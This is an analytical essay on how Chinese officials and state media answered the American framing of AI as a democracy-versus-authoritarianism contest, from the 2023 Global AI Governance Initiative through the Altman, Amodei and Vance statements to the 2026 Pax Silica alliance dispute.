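# Chinese replies to the framing of AI as a contest between democracy and authoritarianism

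## The Chinese objection as first stated in October 2023

American officials and the heads of American AI companies have described AI development as a contest that democracies must win against authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both published versions of this argument in 2024. The Chinese government replies that this description sorts countries by political system and is meant to hold China back. The wording matters in practice because, if the danger is a type of government, refusing to sell that government advanced chips is a defense of freedom, it is clear which countries belong in an AI alliance, and those countries can claim to write the rules for everyone else. China has a much better case for buying the chips and helping to write the rules if the danger is the technology, or how any state might use it.

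The standard Chinese version of the objection is in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), a short statement of principles. President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on October 18, 2023, at a forum for countries taking part in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. Five days later, Zhang, China's ambassador to the United Nations, sent the English text to the Secretary-General and asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

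### Who speaks for China

Many Chinese bodies have answered the American argument, with differing authority. A text that the president announces and a ministry publishes, like the Initiative, is the position of the state. Statements from individual ministries rank next. The Foreign Ministry's most formal reply is a written Spokesperson's Statement; its spokespersons speak more loosely when they take questions at regular press conferences. When the state broadcaster CCTV asked about the American Summit for Democracy in December 2021, the spokesman Wang Wenbin first pointed to the Statement already on record, then remarked on how few people had watched the summit's live video (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on December 13, 2021*, 2021). The Commerce Ministry speaks on trade, including export controls, and can follow its statements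 with countermeasures.

Commentaries in state media are evidence of what the authorities are content to see published, but they are not government statements. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and its commentaries are a good guide to the party line. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes both official texts and its own commentary. A week before the 2021 summit, for instance, Xinhua (2021) accused Washington of drawing a line between "us" and "them." The ministry issued its formal Statement nine days later. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, is often harsher than any ministry. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to CCTV, which outsiders read for hints of official thinking.

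On October 18, 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named no country in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Commerce Ministry did name the United States, but it was replying to new American chip rules, and its complaint was about the abuse of export controls. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) included that reply in a story about the Initiative, under a headline that contrasted Chinese openness with a "US blockade."

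### The clauses on access and exclusion

Much of the Initiative could appear in a Western document, including its provisions on risk-based testing, human control, privacy, and fairness in data. The objection to American policy is in a single paragraph on mutual respect between countries, which begins by stating that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system." "Social system" (社会制度) is the ordinary Chinese term for a state's political and economic order, socialist or capitalist, so under this clause a country's form of government is no reason to allow it less AI.

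China calls for shared knowledge and open-source technology, and opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that raise barriers and disrupt the AI supply chain. "Unilateral coercive measures" is a UN term for sanctions and similar pressure that a state applies on its own authority.

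Readers tend to treat these two prohibitions as one. *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a ChinaTalk newsletter column by Oxford doctoral student Sihao Huang, describes China as criticizing Western monopolies and coercive measures *for* drawing ideological lines. The Initiative keeps the two separate. Even if Washington denied the ideological charge completely, it would still face the economic one, because a chip ban disrupts the supply chain whatever its motive. The English text of the ideological prohibition covers a coalition of democracies only if its members formed it to obstruct others.

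The Foreign Ministry favored the sentence on ideological lines over the one on monopolies and coercion, including only the former in its launch-day list of the Initiative's "core components". IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a news note from an association of privacy professionals, highlighted the same sentence a day later.

The Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), is sharper than the official English in several places.

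| Chinese | Literal sense | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 恶意阻挠 | maliciously obstruct (other countries' AI development) | "obstruct" |
| 恶意阻断 | maliciously cut off (the global AI supply chain) | "disrupting" |
| 利用人工智能技术优势 | exploit an advantage in AI technology (to manipulate opinion) | "using AI technologies" |
| 接受他国法律管辖 | accept the other country's legal jurisdiction (when selling AI there) | no equivalent |

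The Chinese text contains an accusation of bad faith where the English has a complaint about conduct. The English is milder but, on supply chains, broader, because a government with a real security motive can answer a charge of malice but not a flat rule against disruption. The Chinese warning in the third row is against those who exploit a technological *advantage*, so it applies to whoever is ahead, which in 2023 meant chiefly the United States. The English version covers every user of AI.

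The ministry's translators did not always omit "maliciously". The word appears in the English version of *中国关于全球数字治理有关问题的立场*, a ministry paper on digital governance from five months earlier, and in the bilingual copy that the government gave the UN. The October omission may have been an attempt to soften the text for foreigners. It may also have been due to haste, because the English also lacks a clause on accepting local jurisdiction that would have pleased most foreign governments.

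### Where the phrase came from

意识形态划线 means drawing lines by ideology, and earlier Chinese writing on diplomacy uses it for something China itself should avoid. A 2002 essay in the Chinese journal *Contemporary International Relations*, printed just ahead of Ye Zicheng's *采取与环境变化相适应的外交战略* (2002), presents the history as a painful lesson. The People's Republic first "leaned to one side," toward the Soviet Union, then struck out "with two fists" at both superpowers, and later tried to assemble a single line of countries against Moscow. In the essayist's account, China did not grasp until the 1987 party congress that shared or opposed ideology should not decide its relations with other states. After 1989, as communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, China held to the rule of *not* drawing lines by ideology (不以意识形态划线), and the essayist credits that rule with getting it out of a very difficult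 diplomatic position. This is one journal essay, not a state paper, but it helps explain the tone of the later charge, in which Chinese officials accuse the United States of a mistake that China believes it has given up.

By December 2021 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was using the phrase against Washington. The White House's *Summit for Democracy Summary of Proceedings* (2021) reports that President Biden convened more than 275 participants and called the defense of democracy "the defining challenge of our time." The ministry's reply, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Statement on the "Summit for Democracy"* (2021), did not mention AI, but it accused the United States of "drawing the ideological line" and of trying to split the world into "democratic" and "non-democratic" camps.

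The ministry took another year and a half to apply the phrase to AI. In November 2022, China submitted a paper on AI ethics to a meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva (Xinhua, 2022). The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) already opposes exclusive groups and the malicious obstruction of other countries' technology in its section on international cooperation, but that section does not mention ideology. *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released on May 25, 2023, opposes both ideological lines and exclusive groups in its section on AI, in nearly the same wording as the October 2023 text. At the Security Council that July, the ambassador returned to the older complaint, saying that "a certain developed country" built "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit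 of technological hegemony (Zhang, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, 2023).

Much of the October sentence was therefore about five months old when Xi launched the Initiative. The clause on "social system", which ties the objection most directly to forms of government, has no counterpart in the May paper. Xi's backing was also new.

### The chip rules of the day before

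On October 17, 2023, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls on advanced chips that it had introduced a year earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) sets out the changes. The bureau stopped considering how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and restricted any chip above either the existing performance threshold or a new one for "performance density," meant to stop manufacturers from designing around the rule. Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, now needed a license to obtain controlled chips anywhere in the world. The bureau also added 13 Chinese entities, two firms and their subsidiaries, to its trade blacklist.

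The Initiative was almost certainly not a reply to the updated controls issued a day earlier. A government is unlikely to draft and clear such a text overnight, and the sentence on ideological lines had been in print since May. The original controls of October 2022 are a likelier target. Huang reads the ambassador's July speech as a reference to American chip controls. Huang also points out that Britain was to host its AI Safety Summit two weeks after Xi's announcement, so China was stating its terms beforehand.

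The Chinese objection to coercive measures fits the chip rules closely, but the objection to ideological lines fits them less well. The bureau's reasons were mainly military: weapons design, faster battlefield decisions, electronic warfare, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion," by which civilian technology serves the armed forces. The bureau used the American arms embargo, which applied to 22 countries including China, to decide which countries to cover, and its announcement does not mention democracy. Politics still played a part. The bureau also cited facial recognition systems that support human rights abuses, Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler spoke of technologies "advancing repression," and an embargo list is itself a political judgment. But the 2021 summit is a clearer example of sorting countries into democracies and the rest.

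### How neutral the Initiative is

The Initiative calls for AI to follow "humanity's common values," including democracy and freedom. It also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order." These principles conflict if democracy is taken to mean competitive elections. For example, a foreign AI service that helped people in a one-party state organize an opposition would promote democracy in that sense but violate the principle against interference.

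Chinese officials see no conflict, because they hold that outsiders may not judge whether a country is democratic. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that a country's own people should decide this (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi*, 2021). His spokesman Zhao Lijian called it undemocratic to measure diverse systems "with a single yardstick" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on December 6, 2021*, 2021). The formal Statement of December 2021 describes China's system as "whole-process people's democracy," a mix of elections and consultation under Communist Party leadership.

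If a country's people are to judge whether it is democratic, they need some way to say that it is not, but the only channels the Statement mentions are led by the Party. In practice, each government certifies itself as democratic. The ministry also broke its own rule by spending the first part of the Statement judging American democracy from outside, calling it "rule of the minority elite."

*Framing AI at the UN* (2026), by Dominik Mierzejewski and Martyna Sulima Samujłło of the University of Lodz, identifies deliberate "normative ambiguity" as the central feature of China's statements on AI at the UN in 2024 and 2025. "Democracy" in the 2023 Initiative looks like an earlier example, since governments of every kind can endorse the word without agreeing on its meaning.

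China's opposition to drawing ideological lines may be sincere, but it is itself a political position in favor of state sovereignty. In the Initiative, China asks that no country be disadvantaged because of its political system and that nobody use AI to change that system from abroad. It does not ask other countries to adopt its own system. Elected governments also gain something from this. The clause against manipulating public opinion covers foreign meddling in an American election as much as a foreign chatbot in China, and the duty to obey local law also applies to Chinese companies overseas. There is also a serious argument that states with different kinds of government can share rules on a dangerous technology only if those rules leave the form of government alone.

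The Initiative defends state sovereignty and has general clauses on privacy and discrimination, but none that bars a government from using AI to watch or censor its own population. The ministry's May 2023 paper is more explicit. It opposes mass surveillance "against other States" and affirms each state's right to stop online content that undermines national security. Domestic surveillance was the human rights concern behind the American chip rules, and the Chinese text's only reply is that outsiders lack standing to raise it. Huang notes that in 2021 China had joined a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that would have banned its own practices. An editor's note in the same column adds that China's internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, an American site for sharing AI models, which is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's call for open-source AI.

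China has kept the 2023 text in use, submitting the Initiative again to a UN commission in November 2025 as *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025). Its newer language gives sovereignty more prominence. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), published in July, calls for respect for "digital sovereignty," including each country's right to choose its own AI products, and insists that no country be forced to take sides. It does not contain the phrase about ideological lines.

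## The American essays of 2024 and the reply to JD Vance in February 2025

The two best-known American statements of the contest between democratic and authoritarian AI came after China published the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Sam Altman's appeared nine months later and Dario Amodei's a year later.

### Altman's op-ed

In "Who will control the future of AI?", published in The Washington Post on July 25, 2024, Altman wrote that the world must choose between a global AI that "the United States and allied nations" develop and share widely, and an authoritarian one that states or movements with other values use to extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He named Russia, quoting Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will rule the world, and China, which aims to lead the field by 2030. He predicted that if such governments got ahead, they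 would keep the scientific and medical benefits to themselves, make companies hand over user data, and build new tools for spying and cyberattacks.

Altman called for a US-led coalition of "like-minded countries." His proposals included better protection against theft at American companies, especially for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. He also wanted government and industry to build many more data centers and power plants and train more engineers. He urged Washington to settle its trade policy for AI, including how it would apply export controls and which chips and data could sit in data centers abroad. Altman expected the American lead to draw more countries into the coalition, and he said openly that this meant "exporting the values that the technology upholds."

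The fourth proposal was for global norms. Altman suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or like ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, or a fund to help countries buy computing power if they commit to "democratic AI protocols." He also wrote that setting norms "will require us to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue." That sentence is hard to reconcile with his "no third option," and most press coverage left it out, which made the op-ed seem starker than it was. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* quoted the fourth proposal at length without the sentence, and Ma's Fortune article, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'* (2024), summarized all four proposals but also omitted it.

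Still, Altman's emphasis had changed considerably by 2024, when he treated China as a rival that those writing the rules should talk to. In June 2023 he had told a Beijing conference by video link that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher," and said that China should play a key role in shaping safety rules, according to The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines*. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want to stay ahead of China and also want its help with safety.

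The op-ed never defines "democratic AI." In May 2025, when OpenAI announced a program to build data centers with foreign governments, it defined the term as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles." The next day Altman told a Senate committee that "we want the whole world on the US stack," meaning American products from the chips up to the applications. *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* (Hendrix, 2025) reported both statements, along with doubts that a company can spread democracy by working closely with the US government while American democracy is itself in trouble. It also noted that Altman was about to leave for the Middle East, where technology executives would mix with Saudi ministers at an investment forum. If Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, can be a customer for democratic AI, the Chinese suspicion that "democratic"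 means "aligned with Washington" has some basis.

### Amodei's entente

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published in October 2024, is mostly about medicine and economic growth. In a section on peace and governance, Amodei writes that he sees "no strong reason to believe" AI will favor democracy by itself. He thinks it will probably make propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on, much better. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states.

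His "current guess" at how to get there is an "entente strategy." He credits the phrase to the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute. The strategy has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one." It does this by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
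2. The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority. Amodei calls this the stick.
3. The coalition offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries. In exchange they support its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
4. The worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off taking the same bargain. They "give up competing with democracies," receive the benefits, and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

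Amodei hopes the result will be an "eternal 1991." The Soviet Union broke up that year, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's idea of a final triumph of liberal democracy seemed plausible to many people. Amodei wants that moment to last, and he hopes AI will then change autocracies from within. Democracies could supply information and AI services that autocracies lack the technical ability to block or monitor, and dissidents could carry an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

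The Chinese objection applies much better to Amodei's plan than to the mainly military case for the October 2023 chip rules. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would deliberately obstruct other countries' access to AI hardware and aim to spread democracy. The Initiative had condemned all three elements a year earlier, the last in its clause against using AI to interfere in other countries' social systems. The Chinese Communist Party, which survived the years around 1991 while other communist parties fell, would almost certainly see the plan's end state as its own removal from power.

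Amodei excludes nobody permanently, because the bargain in step 4 is open to adversaries. He also gives a reason to care about regime type that does not depend on rivalry, which is that AI makes repression easier. He says the plan will be very difficult and will require "extraordinarily wise decisions" about incentives and pressure. But a one-party state could join only by giving up the competition and tolerating a strategy to promote democracy, which comes close to consenting to its own replacement. Since it cannot accept those terms, the offer does little to make the coalition inclusive.

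Some of the sharpest criticism of the entente was American. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He also reports that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China," which is roughly how Chinese officials describe it.

### No official answer in 2024

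There is no sign that any Chinese ministry or state outlet answered Altman's op-ed or Amodei's essay at the time. At the Foreign Ministry's briefing the day after the op-ed, reporters asked about the Paris Olympics, the war in Ukraine and NATO's nuclear weapons, and nobody mentioned Altman or AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 26, 2024*, 2024). The ministry briefs reporters on most working days, so it may have made a passing remark on another date. The lack of a reply is also less certain for Amodei's essay than for Altman's op-ed.

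A lack of reply would not be surprising, because the spokespersons at these briefings mostly answer reporters' questions and are more likely to criticize a foreign government than a company executive. The Initiative was a reply to American policy as China saw it in 2023, so it should not be quoted as China's reply to Altman or Amodei, although its objection applies better to their two later essays than to that policy.

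### Vance in Paris

The clearest early exchange followed US Vice President JD Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and spent much of the early part of the speech on European regulation. He then turned to authoritarian governments. Voice of America (2025) quoted him as saying "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech." He also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their military intelligence, capture foreign data, and spread propaganda.

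Vance did not name China, but he left little doubt that he meant it. In a transcript from Grabien, a news video archive, he cites security cameras and 5G equipment as examples of cheap technology that authoritarian regimes subsidize and export. Partnering with such regimes, he said, "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that wants to seize its information infrastructure. A report by the French news agency AFP, carried in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2025), called the remarks a "thinly veiled shot at China."

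At the Foreign Ministry's briefing the next day, February 12, an AFP reporter said that Vance had accused authoritarian regimes of using AI to control their citizens and of subsidizing cheap technology for export, and that the United States had not signed the summit's joint statement. The reporter asked for China's response. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China takes AI safety seriously, supports its entrepreneurs, helps developing countries build capacity, and favors open-source technology. He ended by saying that China opposes "drawing lines along ideological difference," overstretching the idea of national security, and politicizing trade and technology. The full exchange is in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025).

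Guo had given nearly the same answer two days earlier, before Vance spoke. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025* (2025) records a question from China Daily, a state newspaper, about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a powerful AI model anyone could use for free. Guo's answer contains nearly every sentence of his later reply to Vance, including the one on ideological lines. The later reply was therefore the ministry's stock answer on AI, prompted by a reporter's question about Vance.

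News outlets described Guo's statement differently. The Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior titled its story *China slams Vance's 'authoritarian regimes' jibe on accessing AI*, but "slams" is a strong verb for a prepared paragraph that mentions neither Vance nor the United States. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) was more accurate, saying that Guo "reiterated" China's position. The newspaper also quoted harsher criticism from Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, who blamed "hegemony" for holding back AI.

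The formula works better against some of Vance's points than others. It works best against his advice on choosing partners, because he told foreign governments to avoid a class of suppliers over the political systems they come from, which is clearly drawing a line by ideology. On subsidized exports, Guo gave a partial answer by presenting cheap and open Chinese AI as a service to poorer countries. Vance had anticipated this with a Silicon Valley saying, that if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product. Guo rejected the warning about infrastructure as overstretching national security, but gave no reason to think it false.

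Guo did not deny or defend the control of citizens, or even use the ministry's usual argument that outsiders have no standing to judge. He also did not make the easy argument that Washington had separated itself from most of the democracies present by not signing the joint statement. China, France, Germany and India were among its 61 signatories, but the United States and Britain were not.

### Two fuller Chinese answers

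Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, made a more substantial argument at a side event of the same summit. She does not speak for the ministry, and the version she published afterward, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), does not mention Vance. It describes Chinese worries about AI safety on two levels, the risks of present applications and the risks of more powerful future systems, and adds a third, "geopolitical interference." On this view, the rivalry is itself a safety problem because it stops the two countries with the most advanced AI from working together on the first two kinds of risk.

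Fu recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries stay at odds and turn advanced AI on each other, the machines "are more likely to gain the upper hand." Amodei wrote that democracies should have the upper hand over autocracies. Much of the disagreement is over whether the greater danger is that people lose control of AI altogether, or that a government keeps firm control of its AI and turns it on its citizens. A race makes the first danger more likely, and an American victory would not necessarily help. Altman's 2023 appeal to Beijing rested on similar reasoning. Fu says little about the second danger. She lists "urban management" among the fields in which Chinese AI is spreading fast, but does not discuss how much of that is policing.

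Her account of who caused the trouble is also one-sided. She writes of "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" but never suggests that Chinese conduct might have contributed. She can, however, point to concrete cooperation. China signed the declaration of Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity building by consensus, with support from more than 140 countries.

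Fu also defends Chinese companies' preference for open-source AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist on the same panel, worried that bad actors could misuse open models, though by her account he conceded that openness makes flaws easier to find. Altman's op-ed had predicted that authoritarian regimes would keep a close hold on the benefits of AI. DeepSeek undercut that prediction within about six months by giving its model away, though this does not settle his other predictions, about data and spying.

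An unnamed Chinese engineer also rebutted Amodei's article on what DeepSeek's success meant for export controls. The rebuttal circulated widely in China, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it in *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. Amodei's article shares a premise with his entente essay, that denying China chips can decide who leads, and the engineer thinks this is out of date. He argues that DeepSeek had no secret and no revolutionary design, and that any team with enough money and skill could have reached the same point by following published research. In his view, controls might change how AI spreads but could no longer stop it.

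The engineer concedes that in the short term the controls make the best chips harder to get and may delay some Chinese breakthroughs. That is nearly enough for Amodei, because the first step of the entente requires only a lead, even a temporary one. To refute the strategy, the engineer would have to show that a coalition could not turn a lead of a year or two into a lasting advantage. The engineer asserts this, expressing confidence in capital markets and alternative Chinese hardware, but does not prove it.

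Democracy plays no part in the engineer's argument or in the remarks that the newsletter's author collected from WeChat groups of Chinese AI engineers and investors. Many in those groups thought Amodei partly right but small-minded. One engineer came closest to the subject, complaining that Altman, Amodei and other American executives were all calling for restrictions on Chinese AI, and that the discussion was no longer about technology but about politics and "picking sides." This engineer had no official role but was making the same complaint about blocs as Chinese officials.

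### Core socialist values

Good evidence supports the allegation that Guo did not address, and some of it is in China's published rules. In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed rules for generative AI, which produces text and images. O'Shaughnessy (2023) points out in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, that the draft required AI output to "reflect the Socialist Core Values" and banned content that contributed to "subversion of state power." The core socialist values are the Communist Party's official list of national virtues, which includes "democracy" and "freedom," but the Party decides what they mean. The draft imposed duties on private companies and did not describe the government's own use of AI.

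The requirement remained in place after the draft stage. In July 2026 the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an advocacy group that campaigns against authoritarian governments, wrote that Chinese regulations require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and that politically sensitive topics are censored. HRF (2026) added that critics of AI surveillance in China have faced censorship and reprisals. The group strongly opposes the Chinese government, but its description of the content rule matches the regulator's own draft.

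The Chinese government tells companies within its borders which ideology their software must reflect. This is awkward for its argument that countries should not be treated differently because of their political systems.

Guo could have given a better answer by pointing to the 2023 draft, much of which would be welcome in a democracy. O'Shaughnessy found that it included rules against discrimination and against profiling users, and a way for people to complain when a chatbot's output infringes on their privacy or likeness. He saw little international disagreement over the principles on paper. The draft was also strict enough to slow Chinese companies down, since it required output to be "true and accurate," which nobody knew how to guarantee. A state that put winning an AI race above everything else would not have proposed that. Fu makes a milder version of this case by describing Chinese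 regulation as a balance between innovation and risk.

Guo could also have quoted Vance, who in the same speech attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act for "policing so-called misinformation" and said that stopping adults from reading an opinion is quite different from protecting a child. By his own account, then, democracies also restrict speech online, so such restrictions don't separate democracies from other governments.

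That answer would have narrowed the charge but not refuted it. Europeans can campaign against the Digital Services Act, challenge it in court, and vote for parties that would repeal it. A Chinese critic of the content rules risks the reprisals that the Human Rights Foundation describes, and the rules forbid chatbots to help make the critic's case if officials call it subversion. O'Shaughnessy argues that similar principles produce different results under different institutions, and that the key difference is whether anyone independent can see how regulators use their discretion. This reason for considering a country's political system has nothing to do with holding China back.

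China's censorship at home does not by itself give other countries a reason to refuse Chinese AI, as Vance wanted them to. A government can censor its own people and still sell sound equipment abroad, so his case to foreign buyers rested mainly on the claims about data and infrastructure. Domestic censorship is harder to separate from exports with chatbots than with 5G equipment, however, because a company may well sell overseas the same model it trained to satisfy Chinese censors.

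## The argument over AI alliances between governments, 2025 to 2026

When Guo Jiakun answered Vance in February 2025, the Chinese and American governments were arguing over how to describe each other's political systems. By August 2026, the dispute had shifted to which international groups a country like Kazakhstan could belong to. The United States had set up a group of partners for AI supply chains, China had founded an AI organization, and American officials had drafted a letter telling countries they could not be in both.

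### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on December 12, 2025, when the first members signed a short declaration. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, organizes the initiative. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes its aim as building a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China on the supply chains behind AI.

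The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention China. Its signatories want secure supplies of everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and the most advanced models. Most of their commitments are loosely worded, with verbs such as "encourage," "seek" and "endeavor." They will try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. They also see a need to coordinate against "overcapacity" and dumping, which are standard Western complaints about Chinese industry. They see a similar need to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technologies, which would naturally cover export controls.

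At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 economies signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They supported light regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, and easier cross-border investment, and agreed to explore exporting "our AI stack" together. They describe their shared values as "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law."

Neither document mentions democracy. Both separate insiders from outsiders with the word "trusted," which neither defines and which occurs six times in the brief Joint Statement. A government can evidently be trusted without holding competitive elections, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, were the eighth and ninth countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*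 (2026) reported that ten more countries joined in one week in June. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and notes that critics find it odd to leave out Canada and Mexico.

These texts offer little support for the Chinese charge of drawing ideological lines. The charge of forming exclusive groups fits better, though the State Department rejects that too, saying in a statement quoted by The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others." Carnegie Endowment (2026), in an analysis of India's accession, reports that some observers see a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply. Bean records nearly the opposite complaint, that the group is non-binding and unfocused. Both complaints can be right, because the declaration is too loose to cut China off from anything, but the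 members' national export controls can do so, and those controls work better when governments enforce them together.

### Chinese statements from June to August 2026

On June 5, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about Western media reports that the AI race had become a contest between China and the United States, which could, in the journalist's words, intensify "bloc confrontation." Mao replied that AI "is not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and should not slide into confrontation, according to the translation in Zhao's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (2026). She said China wanted a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development and mentioned its plan for a new AI organization, but accused nobody by name. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) has the same content under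 a headline about "Western hype."

A People's Daily commentary later that month was more direct. It said the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" or rival spheres of influence in AI, as reported by Tian (2026) in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*. The commentary accused "some people" in the United States of a "zero-sum mentality," citing investment restrictions, chip export controls and limits on cloud computing. But it also called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries. Trump had visited Beijing only a month earlier, and the party's newspaper was trying to protect negotiations while criticizing US policy.

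Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, the day after the new organization's founding ceremony. He said AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country." Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, takes this as a pointed reference to the United States. Xi also offered to give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years, set up AI cooperation centers with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*.

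On August 14 Reuters reported on a leaked letter that the State Department had drafted to the 35 signatories of the Joint Statement (summarized in China Economic Review, *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race*, 2026). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. It described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that its message was "you can't have it both ways." Reuters could not determine when Washington planned to send the letter or whether officials might still change it.

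*US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, a Global Times article of August 16 (Qi and Yin, 2026), quoted Li Yong, of a Chinese society for the study of the World Trade Organization, as saying Washington was "drawing a digital curtain" to split the global market in two. Asked at a briefing three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China firmly opposed taking sides and "camp-based confrontation" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). He said that every country had the right to choose its partners according to its own conditions and needs, and that others should respect its "digital sovereignty."

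Lin had a good case here, better than Guo had against Vance. The Pax Silica declaration contains no rule against joining other groups, so the letter would have added a condition after governments had signed. Washington does have reason to want that condition. A partner with access to restricted technology could pass it on, and one that sets its standards with Beijing may be less useful in a supply chain designed to reduce dependence on China. But these concerns are about leaks and reliability, and would apply equally to democracies and monarchies.

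### From "ideological lines" to "digital sovereignty"

Guo's phrase about ideological lines does not appear in the reported answers of June 5 and August 19, or in the August 21 speech by Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI. Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, warned against letting "a few countries or companies" monopolize AI resources. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin repeated the warning in September at a training workshop for officials from developing countries (Global Times, *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value*, 2026). The 2023 Initiative already included opposition to technological monopolies, but the mention of companies alongside countries is a newer emphasis.

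One likely reason is that the United States changed its own language first. The Biden administration had convened a summit for democracies. The Trump administration presented Pax Silica as "economic statecraft" in the service of American national interests, in the words of NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Bean says its purpose is to sustain American leadership in critical technologies. Because the United States has just signed up Qatar, which is not a democracy, it is much easier to accuse it of wanting a monopoly than of sorting countries by ideology.

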